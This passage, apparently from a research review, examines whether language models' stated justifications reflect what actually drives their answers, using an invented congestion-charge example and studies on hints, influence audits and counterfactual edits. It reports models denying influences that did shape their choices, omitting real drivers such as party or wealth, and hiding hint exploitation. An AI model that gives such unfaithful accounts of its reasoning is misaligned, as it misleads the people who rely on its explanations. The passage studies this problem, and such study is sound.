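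The contradictions don't prove that the models chose an answer first and then looked for reasons. Reversing a question may change which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then produce the answer. In the median model, 52% of the flagged pairs contained inconsistent facts but no change of argument, so recall could explain many of them. But 18% contained a change of argument with the same facts, which a difference in recall can't explain. The researchers also found that the models' internal states partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

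This kind of unfaithfulness is harder to find with stances, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, because there may be good arguments on both sides. If a model predicts that the nurse opposes the charge in one reply and supports it in another, each justification may be reasonable. But the model might still contradict itself, for example by predicting that she agrees both that the city should introduce the charge and that it should not.

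### Influences pushed in both directions

Moral choices resemble political stances in that people disagree about the right answer. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had five models choose which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality, and each contained one to ten people. The researchers showed every pair in both orders.

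They then added one of seven influences to the prompt, such as a survey result, a preference stated by the user, or three worked examples. Each influence had two versions that differed only in the group they favoured. On average, adding an influence changed how often a model chose a group by 15.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when they repeated the original prompt.

Comparing the two versions shows whether a model responds to the direction of the influence. GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off chose the old over the young 42% of the time without any influence. This fell to 11% when the user preferred to save the young, and to 26% even when the user preferred to save the old. Blandfort and colleagues call an effect in the wrong direction a *backfire*. Backfires made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in this task and 10.5% in a second task, which used questions from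 BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes.

For models that reasoned before choosing, another model classified their reasoning traces. It recorded whether each trace followed the influence, claimed to ignore it, argued against it, mentioned it without a clear response or left it out. It also checked each trace for 17 kinds of reason, including saving more lives and avoiding discrimination, and recorded whether the trace omitted each one, only mentioned it or claimed to act on it. It then picked the main reason.

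The traces often acknowledged the influence. The researchers examined cases where an influence was present and the model saved the group that was smaller by at least two people. In most of the cases where they could identify a main reason, it was the influence. Traces that argued against an influence also seem fairly accurate as a group, since the median effect in those comparisons was zero. Some comparisons showed large effects although most of the traces didn't mention the influence. Each compared about eight replies with the influence to eight without, so chance probably explains some of these effects.

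Some of the coded reasons also contradicted the choice. When models saved the smaller group without any influence, the main reason in 11.4% of the traces was saving more lives. Nearly all of these traces came from DeepSeek V3.2, which seems to have confused the two options. A researcher who counted reasons without checking them against the choices would have recorded these traces as showing a concern for saving lives.

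### Asking whether an influence mattered

In a further experiment, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model, after it had chosen, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it and whether this had affected its choice. They tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both with reasoning turned off. The table covers the conditions where the influence had a significant effect.

| Model and task | Direction of effect | Replies | Admitted an effect | Noticed the influence but denied an effect |
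|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, saving lives | As intended | 900 | 31.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2, BBQ | As intended | 900 | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, saving lives | As intended | 5,800 | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, BBQ | As intended | 4,500 | 50.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2, saving lives | Backfire | 2,700 | 16.5% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2, BBQ | Backfire | 2,400 | 24.6% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, saving lives | Backfire | 100 | 92.0% | 2.0% |

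The paper emphasises that in 78% of the backfire replies, the model noticed the influence but denied that it had affected the choice. Almost all of these replies came from GPT-5.2. Where the influence worked as intended, the models almost always noticed it, and they admitted an effect in about 57% of the 12,100 replies. This is much better than the hint experiments might lead us to expect, probably in part because the researchers asked about influences directly.

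Many of the denials may also be true. The researchers identified backfires by comparing whole conditions, then counted every sampled reply from a backfiring condition, including those that went along with the influence. In the example above, the user's preference for saving the old lowered the share of choices for the old from 42% to 26%. Changing 16 of every 100 choices could cause this drop, and the model could then truthfully deny any effect on the other 84.

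In one of the denials quoted in the paper, for example, GPT-5.2 noted a remark that people tend to prefer saving the elderly, but wrote that it had chosen the other group because that group was larger, three people to two. Without any influence, GPT-5.2 chose the larger group more than 95% of the time when the groups differed in age, so it would probably have made the same choice anyway.

Admissions can be wrong for the same reason. If an influence changes 20 choices in 100 and the model admits an effect on 79 of the 100, at least 59 of those admissions are false. The table therefore doesn't show how often the models reported their influences correctly. A better test would check whether models admit an influence more often in the replies it probably changed. For example, GPT-5.2 should admit an effect more often when it saves a smaller group that it would normally have rejected.

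### Explanations from models that act as judges

Researchers often use language models to judge other models' writing and explain their verdicts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether labels affect these verdicts when the texts stay the same. In most of their experiments, a judge compared two summaries with the same meaning, both written by the same language model. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method. The researchers hid the labels, swapped them or replaced them with uninformative badges. The five judges were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

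In the clearest result, the judges gave a verdict on summaries with swapped labels, then saw the correct labels. With a simple prompt, they changed their verdict 76–85% of the time, although the summaries hadn't changed. This might partly reflect a tendency to revise an answer whenever any new information arrives. The rate fell to 5–22% when the judges had to write notes with quotations before scoring the summaries, and then use only those notes. That method also made ties more common, which may account for some of the improvement.

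The paper also reports that explanations changed substantially when the labels changed but the verdict did not. It measures change as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2 and reports values of about 0.75 to 0.81. If these are averages, the cosine similarities were around −0.5 to −0.6, which seems implausible for explanations about the same two summaries. The values may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines.

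The evidence that explanations adopt the favoured label's point of view is weak too. The researchers scored each explanation 1 if it was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it was closer to the opposite one. The highest average, for Mistral-7B, was about 0.43, which is below the score of around 0.5 that explanations unrelated to the labels might get.

The design would work well for stances, with party as the label. A researcher could give a model two descriptions of the nurse that differ only in whether they call her a Republican or a Democrat, and see whether its account of her commute changes even when its prediction doesn't.

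### What could produce these failures

*Fitting reasons to an answer.* A model that writes "oppose" and then gives its reasons may cite a detail that had no effect on the answer, or one it would have interpreted differently after writing "support". But *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate, and that reasoning which comes before the answer can be unfaithful.

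The strength of the model's initial leaning may also affect how faithful its stated reasons are. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models leaned strongly towards an answer, they mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Researchers often treat this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, but the paper found that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the leaning was weak. If this also holds for stances, we should be most suspicious of justifications for residents whose predictions are close to 50/50.

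*Imitating how people argue.* A model that has learned from human writing will tend to leave out party, as people do, and exaggerate the usual arguments. Results from Arcuschin and colleagues are some evidence that later training isn't the only cause. Llama 3.1 70B, which had learned to predict text but had no further training to follow instructions, contradicted itself in 3.25% of pairs, compared with 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B, which had that training.

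People rate explanations by how plausible they seem, so training that rewards high ratings may favour reasons that people find acceptable. Training that rewards only correct answers also gives the model no incentive to report what it relied on. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when such training taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

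Young found that models acknowledged a hint in their traces in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from an unauthorised look at the answer key, but in only 35.5% when it referred to the model's own earlier answer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply concealed anything embarrassing, though the difference may be because the answer-key hint included an explicit instruction to use the information. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may comment on things that look wrong and leave ordinary help unmentioned. A party label in a persona prompt looks ordinary, so a model may have little reason to mention it.

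Models' answers can depend on features that nobody would offer as a reason, such as the order of the options. One of Young's hints added no text and only moved a wrong answer to the top of the list. Models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs (about 3%), and some of those switches were probably due to chance. As noted earlier, order can affect models' answers to survey questions much more.

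Blandfort and colleagues also added nonsense to their prompts. Although GPT-5.2 reasoned before choosing, a string of random characters reduced its preference for saving the poor by 5.4%, and a false sum reduced it by about 11%. DeepSeek V3.2 showed no significant effects. Human writing contains few examples of people explaining a moral choice by pointing to a misprint, so we should expect a model trained on it to omit influences like these from its stated reasons almost every time.

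### What clustering does to each failure

A larger sample of justifications reduces random error, but not an error that the justifications share. Let p be the share of predictions that cost really influenced, and q the probability that a justification cites cost. If a researcher collects n independent justifications and uses the share that cite cost to estimate p, the expected squared error is

(q − p)² + q(1 − q) / n.

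Collecting more justifications reduces sampling error, but not the error that arises when stated reasons differ from the real ones. In an invented example, 148 of 400 justifications cite cost, or 37%, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. With 40,000 justifications, the standard error would fall to 0.24 points. But if cost had influenced 10% of the predictions, the estimate would still be about 27 points too high.

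The model may leave a real reason out of its justifications. If it never mentions party, for example, no number of justifications will produce a cluster about party. A larger sample helps only if the model mentions party occasionally. At a rate of 0.5%, 400 justifications would contain about two mentions, which a clustering algorithm would probably discard as noise, while 40,000 would contain about 200, enough to form a cluster. That cluster would be a reason to test the effect of party, but its small size would not show how much party matters.

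The model may give reasons that had no effect on the stance it predicted. If it picks irrelevant details at random, such as one resident's garden and another's age, they will probably end up in small clusters or in the noise. If it gives the same plausible reason every time, that reason may form the largest cluster.

*Wrong weights.* A model sometimes exaggerates the role of a reason, such as cost, and sometimes understates it. These errors cancel out in an average of the stated weights if they are equally large and frequent in both directions, but not if the model always exaggerates. Most cluster counts also ignore weights, so "mainly because of the cost" counts the same as "partly because of the cost".

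As with cost, a model can use the same detail about a resident to justify either stance, as in "works in the centre and would have to pay" and "works in the centre and wants cleaner air". Clustering the reasons for each stance separately can hide this overlap, so it helps to sample several replies for the same resident and check whether the detail appears with both stances.

Repeated sampling can at least show which errors are systematic. Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more replies to the flagged questions from the eight models with the lowest rates of contradiction. On average, 76% of the question pairs still met the criteria for a contradiction, so most of the contradictions were not due to a small sample.

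Combining justifications from several models removes only the errors that the models don't share. In Young's study, the hints came up less often in the replies than in the traces for all 12 models, so a researcher who pooled the replies would still have missed much of the hints' influence.

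## Testing a stated reason by changing the input

The counts of reasons in the invented congestion-charge example fit three explanations: the model predicted opposition because of cost, it added cost as a reason afterwards, or something else produced both the prediction and the reason. To tell these apart, the researcher has to change something and run the model again. A *counterfactual edit* changes only one element of the input, to see whether the output changes.

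### From a reason cluster to a testable claim

"Cost" is too vague to test as it stands, so the researcher first has to decide what should happen if cost is a driver. For example, if driving into the centre were free, the model should predict support from more residents, with the largest increase among the 126 whose predicted opposition came with a mention of cost. It helps to write this down before running the edit, because among 400 new predictions some group will nearly always seem to have changed.

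The researcher can also test details that no justification cites, such as a resident's party. If the justifications leave out nothing important, changing the party should make little difference to the predicted stance.

Most ways of removing the cost objection also change something else. Giving the resident a higher income may suggest more education or a richer neighbourhood. If she switches from car to bus, she no longer pays, but she may also gain from emptier roads. A full refund leaves her description unchanged and adds one sentence to the policy, such as "The city will refund everything a resident pays at the end of each month."

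Because this makes the prompt longer, the researcher should also try adding a sentence of similar length that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as one about how drivers will get their receipts. In a separate conversation, the researcher can ask the model how much the resident would pay in the end. If the answer isn't zero, the model has missed the refund, and an unchanged prediction would be little evidence of whether cost affects the prediction.

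### Subtracting the variation seen with no edit

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the researcher runs the unchanged prompts again as a baseline. These are the results:

| Invented data | Predicted support (of 400) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 220 | 55% |
| Same prompts, run again | 224 | 56% |
| Charge refunded in full | 228 | 57% |
| Every resident a Democrat | 320 | 80% |
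| Every resident a Republican | 120 | 30% |

The refund raised the number of predictions of support by 8 compared with the original run, but rerunning the original prompts unchanged raised it by 4. The difference of 4 predictions, or one percentage point, could be chance.

We can use the individual predictions to estimate how much the difference between two totals varies by chance. Suppose 24 predictions differed between the two unchanged runs, with 14 residents moving to support and 10 to opposition. If the model predicts support for resident i with probability pᵢ, two independent runs disagree about that resident with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Adding this up over all residents gives the expected number of disagreements, which is also the variance of the difference between the two totals. With 24 disagreements, the standard deviation of that difference is about √24 = 4.9. The difference of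 8 for the refund is only 1.6 times this standard deviation, while the difference of 200 between the two party edits is about 40 times it.

One run of each version is enough to detect an effect as large as party's. But a refund that raised a resident's probability of support from 0.2 to 0.3 would usually leave a single prediction unchanged. To detect smaller effects like this, the researcher should run each version perhaps ten times and compare the share of runs that predict support for each resident.

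The researcher should also check the residents for whom the model cited cost. Suppose the refund run differed from the original for 30 residents, with 19 moving to support and 11 to opposition. Even if all 19 were among the 126 residents for whom the model had predicted opposition and cited cost, it still predicted that the other 107 would oppose a charge that would cost them nothing.

The party edits also show that other differences between Democrats and Republicans do not explain the gap. When the researcher makes everyone a Democrat, the 200 original Democrats keep the same descriptions, so about 160 of them should still support the charge. The other 160 supporters must be former Republicans. Support among those 200 people has therefore risen from 30% to 80%, although their incomes, ages and commutes haven't changed.

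Cost appeared in 148 of the 400 justifications, with an odds ratio of 21 for opposition versus support, but removing the cost from the input barely changed the predicted stances. Changing the party shifted predicted support by 50 percentage points, although none of the justifications mentioned party.

### Could party work through a concern about cost?

The word "Republican" might lead the model to represent someone who worries more about paying, and this worry might then produce the prediction. If so, the justification leaves out party but describes the last step correctly. Editing the party label alone can't rule this out, because it would change the attributed worry too.

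The refund is a better test. If worry about paying explained why the model predicts less support among Republicans, a refund should bring them close to the Democrats' 80%. That would require about 100 Republicans to switch from opposition to support, but only 19 residents of either party did.

The researcher can measure this more precisely by running the all-Democrat and all-Republican versions both with and without the refund. If the gap between the parties is 50 points without the refund and 48 with it, only about 2 of the 50 points depend on having to pay. If the gap falls to 10 with the refund, the defender is largely right.

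A weaker form of the reply still holds, because the refund removes only the resident's own expense. The model may represent Republicans as people who object to any new charge on principle, who don't trust the city to return the money, or who fear that shops in the centre will lose customers. A researcher might reasonably have classed all of these objections as cost. Each needs its own edit to the input. To test distrust of the refund, for example, the edit could exempt the resident from the fee altogether. But none of these objections would support the typical justification in the example, which says that the fee would be a burden for someone who has to drive to work.

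### Comparing many details at once

Testing two details shows that one justification left out something important. To judge how faithful a model's explanations are in general, a researcher needs to edit many details and compare each one's effect on the prediction with how often the model cites it. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Walk the Talk?*.

Matton and colleagues built on two earlier tests. By their account, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, 2023) edited individual words and assessed the explanations that models gave for the edited inputs. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (*The Probabilities Also Matter*, 2024) used the same kind of edit but measured faithfulness as a correlation between how much each edit affected the output and whether the explanation mentioned it. Matton and colleagues object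 that an explanation of the edited input may not show how faithfully the model explains the original one. They also wanted to edit whole ideas rather than single words, because explanations usually refer to something like a candidate's age, which a question may express in several places.

In their method, a second language model, GPT-4o, lists the *concepts* in a question, such as the ages of two job candidates. It then rewrites the question, either removing a concept or replacing its value. The researchers ask the model under test the original question and each edited version 50 times.

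The *causal concept effect* of a concept C in a question x is the average change in the distribution of answers across the K edited versions x′ of the question:

CE(x, C) = (1/K) Σ D(P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x)).

Y is the answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

If an edit leaves the answers unchanged, D is 0. If changing a resident's party raises the probability of support from 0.30 to 0.80, D is 0.53. If a refund raises it from 0.55 to 0.57, D is 0.0008.

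The *explanation-implied effect*, EE(x, C), is the share of explanations which imply that the concept influenced the answer. GPT-4o judges this too. The formal definition includes explanations of the edited questions, but in practice the researchers used only explanations of the original. The faithfulness score for a question is the Pearson correlation between the two measures across all its concepts:

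F(x) = correlation of CE(x, C) with EE(x, C).

A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means they tend to cite the less influential ones. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

Estimates from fifty answers per version and a handful of concepts per question would be very noisy, so the researchers used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which bases each estimate partly on similar ones. It assumes that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size across questions, though their direction may differ. A second hierarchical model assumes that faithfulness is similar across questions from the same dataset.

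### What Matton and colleagues found

Matton and colleagues tested three now-outdated models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges in the table are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
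| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The explanations were somewhat faithful on average. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three, had the highest score on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain.

Individual questions are more informative. One describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The models could name either man as generally incompetent or answer that this is undetermined.

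| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected them a lot. Its score on this question was −0.34. It nearly always answered "undetermined", and its explanations said this was because the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, the model often chose the man asking for help, even though the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training taught the model to avoid judging people when a question mentions their social identity, and that the explanations left this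 out.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, but its explanations almost never mentioned wealth either. When the researchers swapped the two men's wealth, the model became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. Explanations can therefore score high even when they omit a concept that strongly affects the model's choice, so a researcher should look at the effects of individual concepts as well as the score.

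In a medical example, a 19-year-old woman with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice, and the model has to choose the best long-term treatment. The fact that she was alert and oriented on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32). Without this information, the model's preferred answer changed from cognitive-behavioural therapy to inpatient psychiatric care. Its explanations never mentioned her mental state but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Her mental state is a medically reasonable influence, so models don't only omit influences that would make their answers look bad.

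The method can also detect faithful explanations. Five of the stereotype questions had fairly objective answers, such as which of two people stayed in a car when the text says one of them stayed in the driver's seat. All three models scored 0.95 on these. This fits the idea that explanations are most reliable when the text settles the answer, but predicting a person's opinion is more like answering the ambiguous questions.

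The score has two limits that matter for stances. First, it depends heavily on which details the researcher includes. If party has an effect of 0.53 for an invented resident but is never cited, while cost has an effect of 0.0008 and appears in 37% of the justifications, the correlation across these two details is −1. Adding three details that have no effect and are never cited, such as the resident's hair colour, raises it to about −0.25, although the justifications are no more faithful. Second, the score ignores direction. If a refund made the model predict less support, cost would count as influential, and justifications that cited the expense as a reason for opposition would improve the score.

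Matton and colleagues measured *direct effects*, meaning that they edited one concept and kept every other concept in the question fixed. This doesn't settle the argument about party and cost, because an edit can hold fixed only what the prompt contains. A party edit therefore measures the effect of a label such as "Republican" together with everything the model infers from it, including any worry about cost.

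### Party and the order of the profile

The large effect of party in the invented example is realistic. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had language models predict how more than 17,000 Americans answered 30 policy questions in a 2021 survey. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its abstract mentions 18 models while one results table lists 30. The best models predicted 72% of individual answers correctly, with about a third fewer errors than always guessing the majority view would produce.

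The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on partisan stereotypes on every issue. They fitted regressions that predict support from the respondents' characteristics, once for the real answers and once for the models' answers, and compared the weights. In a survey of people, such weights can mislead because party is correlated with many things that the survey doesn't record. This is less of a problem with a model, which has no information about a respondent beyond the prompt. But a regression can still misjudge the separate effects of characteristics that usually occur together, such as party and ideology. Changing only the party label, which the researchers did not do, would give stronger evidence.

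Relying on party can also make predictions less accurate. GPT-4.1 nano's median error in estimated support was 24 percentage points among Republicans and 8 among Democrats. If a model predicts that Republicans oppose a policy more uniformly than they do, a faithful justification of that prediction would have to include a stereotype.

Shor and colleagues also tested whether the order of the information matters. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 respondents with the demographic and ideological details in 100 random orders, keeping the wording and facts the same. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates of support ranged from 6 to 20 points depending on the issue, and was at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 issues. For a policy that allows abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, predicted support ranged from 21% to 41%.

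These figures probably overstate the effect of order, because some of the variation may come from random sampling, and the draft reports no runs with the order unchanged to measure it. Suppose the model gave each respondent's more likely answer 90% of the time. Random sampling alone would then give the estimate for 200 respondents a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 points. The highest and lowest of 100 such estimates would typically be about 10 or 11 points apart. Most of the standard deviations in the study were between 1.3 and 2.3 points, so if the model's answers were that random, only a few issues would clearly show an effect of order. If the model's answers had no randomness, order would explain all of the variation.

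The 400 invented predictions therefore need another baseline. Running the same prompts again measures the variation from sampling, but not the variation from harmless changes to the prompt. To measure the second kind, the researcher should also shuffle the details in each description and reword the policy. If shuffling alone moves support by 10 or 12 predictions, the shift of 8 for the refund is even weaker evidence that the refund affects the predictions, though the effect of party would still stand out.

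### Comparing stated effects with SHAP values

Changing one detail in an otherwise complete description can miss the influence of details that overlap. *SHAP values* deal with this by measuring a detail's effect in many combinations. The researcher reveals the details of a case to the model one at a time, in random order, and records how much the prediction changes when each detail appears. Until a detail appears, the prompt contains values borrowed from other cases. The SHAP value φᵢ of detail i is its average contribution over all possible orders:

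φᵢ = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of details revealed before i, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when it has the real values for S only.

Suppose a model predicts that an invented resident has a 0.55 probability of support when given no information about her, 0.30 when given only that she is a Republican, 0.50 when given only that she drives to work, and 0.28 when given both facts. Adding party changes the prediction by −0.25 if it comes first and −0.22 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.235. Adding driving changes it by −0.05 if it comes first and −0.02 if it comes second, for an average of −0.035. The two SHAP values add up to −0.27, the difference between 0.55 and 0.28.

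*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP values with models' own statements about what affects their predictions. Four small open models estimated the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a financial worker's licence would expire. The researchers calculated SHAP values for 250 cases per task. They classed the effect of a numerical feature, such as a company's debt, as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise as the feature increased, negative if they tended to fall, and neutral if there was little correlation. Separately, they asked each model which of the three effects the feature would have.

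Random guessing would be right a third of the time. When the models also had to explain their answers, their statements matched the SHAP values for 57% of features with Gemma 2 9B, 47% with Llama 3.2 3B, 37% with Mistral 7B and 29% with Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over the three tasks. Agreement was lower for every model when it did not have to explain its answers. Disagreements were common even for the three most important features. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models responded to the names of features, for example by treating anything called profit as good. They suggest replacing the names with neutral labels in the prompt to reduce this bias.

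This is limited evidence about justifications because the models never explained a particular prediction. They received the name of a feature and gave a general view of its effect, much as an outsider would. They also did poorly at the tasks, with averages from 0.53 to 0.64 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of their predictions may have had little consistent basis to report. A fairer test for stances would show the model a resident's description and its own prediction, ask which details raised or lowered the probability of support, and compare the reply with SHAP values for that resident.

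That would take many model calls, since even the researchers' relatively efficient method needed about 440 to explain one loan application. If you already suspect a few details, testing them with single edits and combinations of two is usually enough.

### Letting the model write the edit

The researcher can also give the model the profile of a resident who it predicts will oppose the charge, and ask it to make the smallest edit that would change its prediction to support. If it changes only her party and the prediction flips, it has identified an influence that its justifications left out. If it raises her salary and still predicts opposition, it was wrong about what would change its prediction.

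*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) used consistency checks like this one and found that the results depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) adapted the procedure for ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, or whether one sentence followed from another. Each model classified a text, edited it to get a different label, and classified the edited version. The researchers measured faithfulness as the *flip rate*, the share of edits that changed the model's own classification.

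Larger models did much better, with the flip rate rising 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, after controlling for the task, model family and prompt. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label.

One prompt told the model to identify the main reasons for its classification and then edit those parts of the text. The resulting edits were smaller and closer to the human annotations than those from the basic prompt, so a reader would probably have found them more convincing. But they flipped the classification less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt made the explanations look more like human ones without making them better at reflecting what drives the classification.

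The flip rate tends to overstate faithfulness, because a changed label doesn't show that the original label depended on the words the model replaced. A model could flip almost any prediction of opposition to the charge by adding "she has always wanted fewer cars in the centre" to the profile, without revealing why it had made that prediction. The formula also counts any label change that would have happened without an edit.

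This may help explain why larger models look better here while the weaker models scored higher in *Walk the Talk?*. Large models may be better at writing text that gets a chosen label without being better at citing what influenced their original answers. The two studies also used different models and tasks. For stances, the researcher can make the test stricter by allowing the model to change only one existing detail and subtracting the changes seen when the same input is re-run unedited.

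### When an edit changes more than one thing

All of these tests assume that an edit changes only what the researcher wanted to change. The edits that GPT-4o wrote for Matton and colleagues were generally good, but some went wrong. One removed a patient's gender from the opening sentence but left "he" and "his" in the rest. Another was supposed to swap the races of two people but swapped their genders too. A third deleted the result of a scan but left in a question about the mass that the scan had found. The researchers asked GPT-4o to flag incoherent edits, but it rarely flagged any, so people need to read at least a sample of the edits.

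Even a correct edit can have side effects. If a profile mentions that a resident volunteers for Republican candidates, changing only the party label produces a Democrat who volunteers for Republicans, and the model may respond to that contradiction. If the researcher changes the volunteering as well, the edit no longer isolates the label. Deleting the label doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model can guess the party from the other details. In the invented example, the refund may defeat the purpose of the charge, since drivers who get their money back have less reason to stay at home. Some predictions could then change from support to opposition and cancel out a real effect of cost.

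No single edit avoids all side effects, but similar results from several different edits are much more convincing, because the edits are unlikely to share the same side effect. If adding a refund, adding an exemption and cutting the fee to one cent all leave the predictions roughly unchanged, cost is probably not a major influence on them.

### When drivers interact

Two details may each be enough to produce the same prediction. If a profile calls a resident both a Republican and a conservative, changing either word alone may have no effect, and a researcher who tests them separately could conclude that neither matters. Suchecki and Florès found that when they withheld the most influential detail of a persona, another usually took its place. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest editing several at once.

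The refund test could have missed a real effect of cost in the same way. If the Republican label is enough to make the model predict opposition, removing the cost will not change the prediction, even if cost alone would have been enough. The researcher can check this with the 40 Democrats who the model predicted would oppose the charge. Their party makes a prediction of support more likely, so cost is more likely to have decided the outcome. If the refund changes few of these predictions too, party is not masking an effect of cost.

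To measure an interaction, the researcher needs all four combinations of two edits. Let p be the predicted share of support with neither edit, p₁ and p₂ the shares with one edit each, and p₁₂ the share with both. The interaction is

p₁₂ − p₁ − p₂ + p.

If the interaction between two details is zero, their effects add up. If it is large, a statement like "cost matters little" is incomplete, because the effect of cost depends on the other detail. Ten details already give 1,024 combinations, so the researcher has to choose the pairs that seem most likely to interact.

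### Are such tests suitable for self-explanations at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing tests of faithfulness, many of which rely on changing the input, do not suit explanations that language models write about themselves. They base this on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind such tests: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model makes similar predictions for similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently.

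The first two assumptions can fail because a model's answer may change from one run to the next, or because of a missing comma. This is a good reason to distrust a test that removes some words, runs the model once and compares the answers. It is much less of a problem when the researcher runs each version many times and separately measures the effect of harmless changes, roughly as the paper recommends. Testing all four combinations of two details also removes the need to assume the two are independent.

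Another of their objections, that a model may ignore part of the input and rely on what it learned in training, is harder to answer. Models have continued to predict the sentiment of a text after researchers removed every word that expressed one, and have answered questions that lacked the necessary information. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence against an explanation. If the explanation cites a certain word and the prediction stays the same without it, the explanation is probably unfaithful. The refund in the invented example supports the same kind of conclusion.

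An edit to the input can test only what the researcher can change. Suppose the model has learned that congestion charges are usually unpopular before they begin, and this lowers the support it predicts from every resident. Changing a resident's party, income or commute would not reveal this effect. The researcher could compare the charge with a similar policy that has a better reputation, though the two policies would differ in other ways.

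Edited text may also look artificial. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model may refuse to answer an unnatural prompt, or pick up on patterns that another model left when writing the edit. The tested model might then pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its explanations. The invented party edit carries less of this risk because it replaces one common word with another. When a model has to rewrite whole descriptions, the researcher can also have it paraphrase the originals without changing any facts, and use the paraphrases as the baseline.

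## Testing whether justifications help predict the model's next answers

Editing the input tests only the drivers that a researcher thinks to edit. A broader test checks whether reading the reasons for one answer helps an observer predict the next, as accurate reasons should. *Simulatability* is how well an observer (a person or another model) can predict a model's answers to new inputs. To measure what the justifications add, the researcher has the observer make each prediction twice, first without the justification and then with it.

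In the invented congestion-charge example, the researcher writes 200 new profiles, each differing in one or two details from the profile of one of the original 400 residents. The observer reads the original profile, the stance the model predicted for it and the new profile, then guesses the model's prediction for the new one. After reading the model's justification for the original stance, the observer guesses again. The researcher then runs the model on the new profiles and checks the guesses.

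Suppose the observer gets 140 right without the justifications and 152 with them. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without justifications and A₁ the share with them, the *simulatability gain* is

A₁ − A₀ = 0.76 − 0.70 = 0.06,

or 6 percentage points. An observer who starts at 95% can't gain 6 points, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

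normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀) = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20.

The justifications therefore reduced the observer's errors by 20%, from 60 to 48. A normalised gain of 1 would mean that no errors remained, and a negative gain would mean that the observer made more errors with the justifications than without them. The 20% is a net figure, so the observer may have corrected 12 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 20 and made 8 new ones.

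### An early test without a baseline

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of test to free-text justifications. In its opening example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered that it is not.

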